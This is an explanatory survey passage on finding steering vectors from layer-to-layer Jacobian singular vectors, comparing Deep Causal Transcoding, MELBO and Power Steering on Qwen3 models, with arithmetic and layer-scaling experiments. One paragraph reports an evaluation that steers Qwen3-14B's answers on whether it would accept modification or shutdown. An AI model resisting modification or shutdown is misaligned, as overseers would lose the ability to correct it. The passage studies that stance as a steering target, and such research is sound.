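The right singular vectors of the Jacobian from one layer's stream to a later layer's are natural candidates for steering, since small steps along the leading ones change the later layer the most. *Deep Causal Transcoding* compares this approach with ones that take larger steps into account. It models the average change in the later layer when a vector of length R is added to the earlier one, using

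Σₖ (1/k!) ‖Rᵏ T⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

as the error to minimize. Here T⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the k-th derivatives of the change at zero, and T̂⁽ᵏ⁾ those of a simpler model fitted to it. If the simpler model is linear with perpendicular directions, the solution is the SVD of the Jacobian. Changing R rescales the singular values but leaves the directions the same, so this method recommends the same vectors for every step length.

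Higher derivatives matter more as the step grows. If the response along one direction is t and along another is 0.1t², the first is ten times as large at t = 1, but the two are equal at t = 10. The post therefore also fits quadratic and exponential models, which can find directions that are not perpendicular. In its tests on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, vectors from the exponential model generalized best to new prompts, and the exact SVD of the Jacobian gave the least promising results. An approximate SVD, based on 32 random projections of the later layer, often gave more useful vectors than the exact one. The post presents this as further evidence that a model's features are not perpendicular.

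Higher derivatives at the starting point also miss a ReLU neuron that is off, because they are zero too. MELBO, an earlier method closely related to the exponential version, searches for a vector of a chosen length that produces the largest change. It runs the model with the full step, so it can measure the effect of neurons that the step switches on.

*Power Steering* nonetheless reports that Jacobian singular vectors perform about as well as MELBO's vectors. The method starts with random vectors and repeatedly multiplies them by JᵀJ, which turns them towards the leading right singular vectors. It never stores J. Finding the top 12 vectors for a pair of layers takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes.

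The main comparison asked Qwen3-14B whether it would accept modification or shutdown. Its answers changed roughly in proportion to steering strength from −25 to 25. However, the author chose the vector partly because the difference between the two answers' scores responded linearly to it, so this is weak evidence that Jacobian vectors generally behave linearly at such strengths. Stronger steering also produced more responses that did not clearly choose either answer.

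Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* compared the methods on seven evaluations with the same model. The Jacobian vectors performed nearly as well as MELBO when measured by the score of the first answer token, but MELBO did modestly better on generated text. Directions computed from derivatives at the starting point can therefore remain useful for much longer steps.

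Those steps are far from infinitesimal. In Qwen3-8B, a fixed steering strength of 10 made the text incoherent when applied to early layers and had little effect in late ones, because the length of MLP outputs varies about 50-fold across layers. Scaling the steering vector to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream vector gave more consistent results. Jaca and colleagues found that the response was almost exactly proportional to the disturbance only when the disturbance was tiny.

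The Jacobian's singular values did not reliably predict which vector would have the largest effect at these strengths, since lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the model's predictions more than the leading one. In the Qwen3-14B comparison, the author selected the vector labelled 9 out of 12.

In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a lower-ranked vector raised accuracy on short arithmetic problems with variables from about 6% to 90%. The base model usually guessed the answers, but with the vector it worked through the steps. This vector was the best found in a search over 378 pairs of layers. It also raised accuracy on two-digit addition from 0 to 71%, but lowered it on hard word problems from 79 to 68%, possibly because the steering strength suited only the simpler format.

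The leading singular vector for the same pair of layers served as a "bad" example. On the arithmetic problems, the unsteered model's signal along this vector was a third of its signal along a random direction, compared with 3.7 times for the successful vector. High sensitivity to a direction therefore does not mean that the model normally uses it.

### Comparing both kinds of direction

None of these studies tests weight and Jacobian singular vectors on the same model and task. The experiments on weight directions mostly remove or replace existing signals, while the steering experiments add vectors whose length the researcher chooses. The Jacobian steering studies compare their vectors with those from other steering methods, not with weight singular vectors, and Golden's steering examples with detached Jacobians don't include a weight-based comparison either.

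A direct comparison would test the Jacobian and the weight matrix on the same layer, with the same prompts and the same measure of the output. It would also have to vary the step length, because the Jacobian has a built-in advantage for very small steps. For each length, researchers could compare the measured change with the change that each set of singular values predicts, and record how many gates switched. Deletions would need a separate test, since the ReLU example shows that the direction with the largest effect when pushed may have no effect when deleted.
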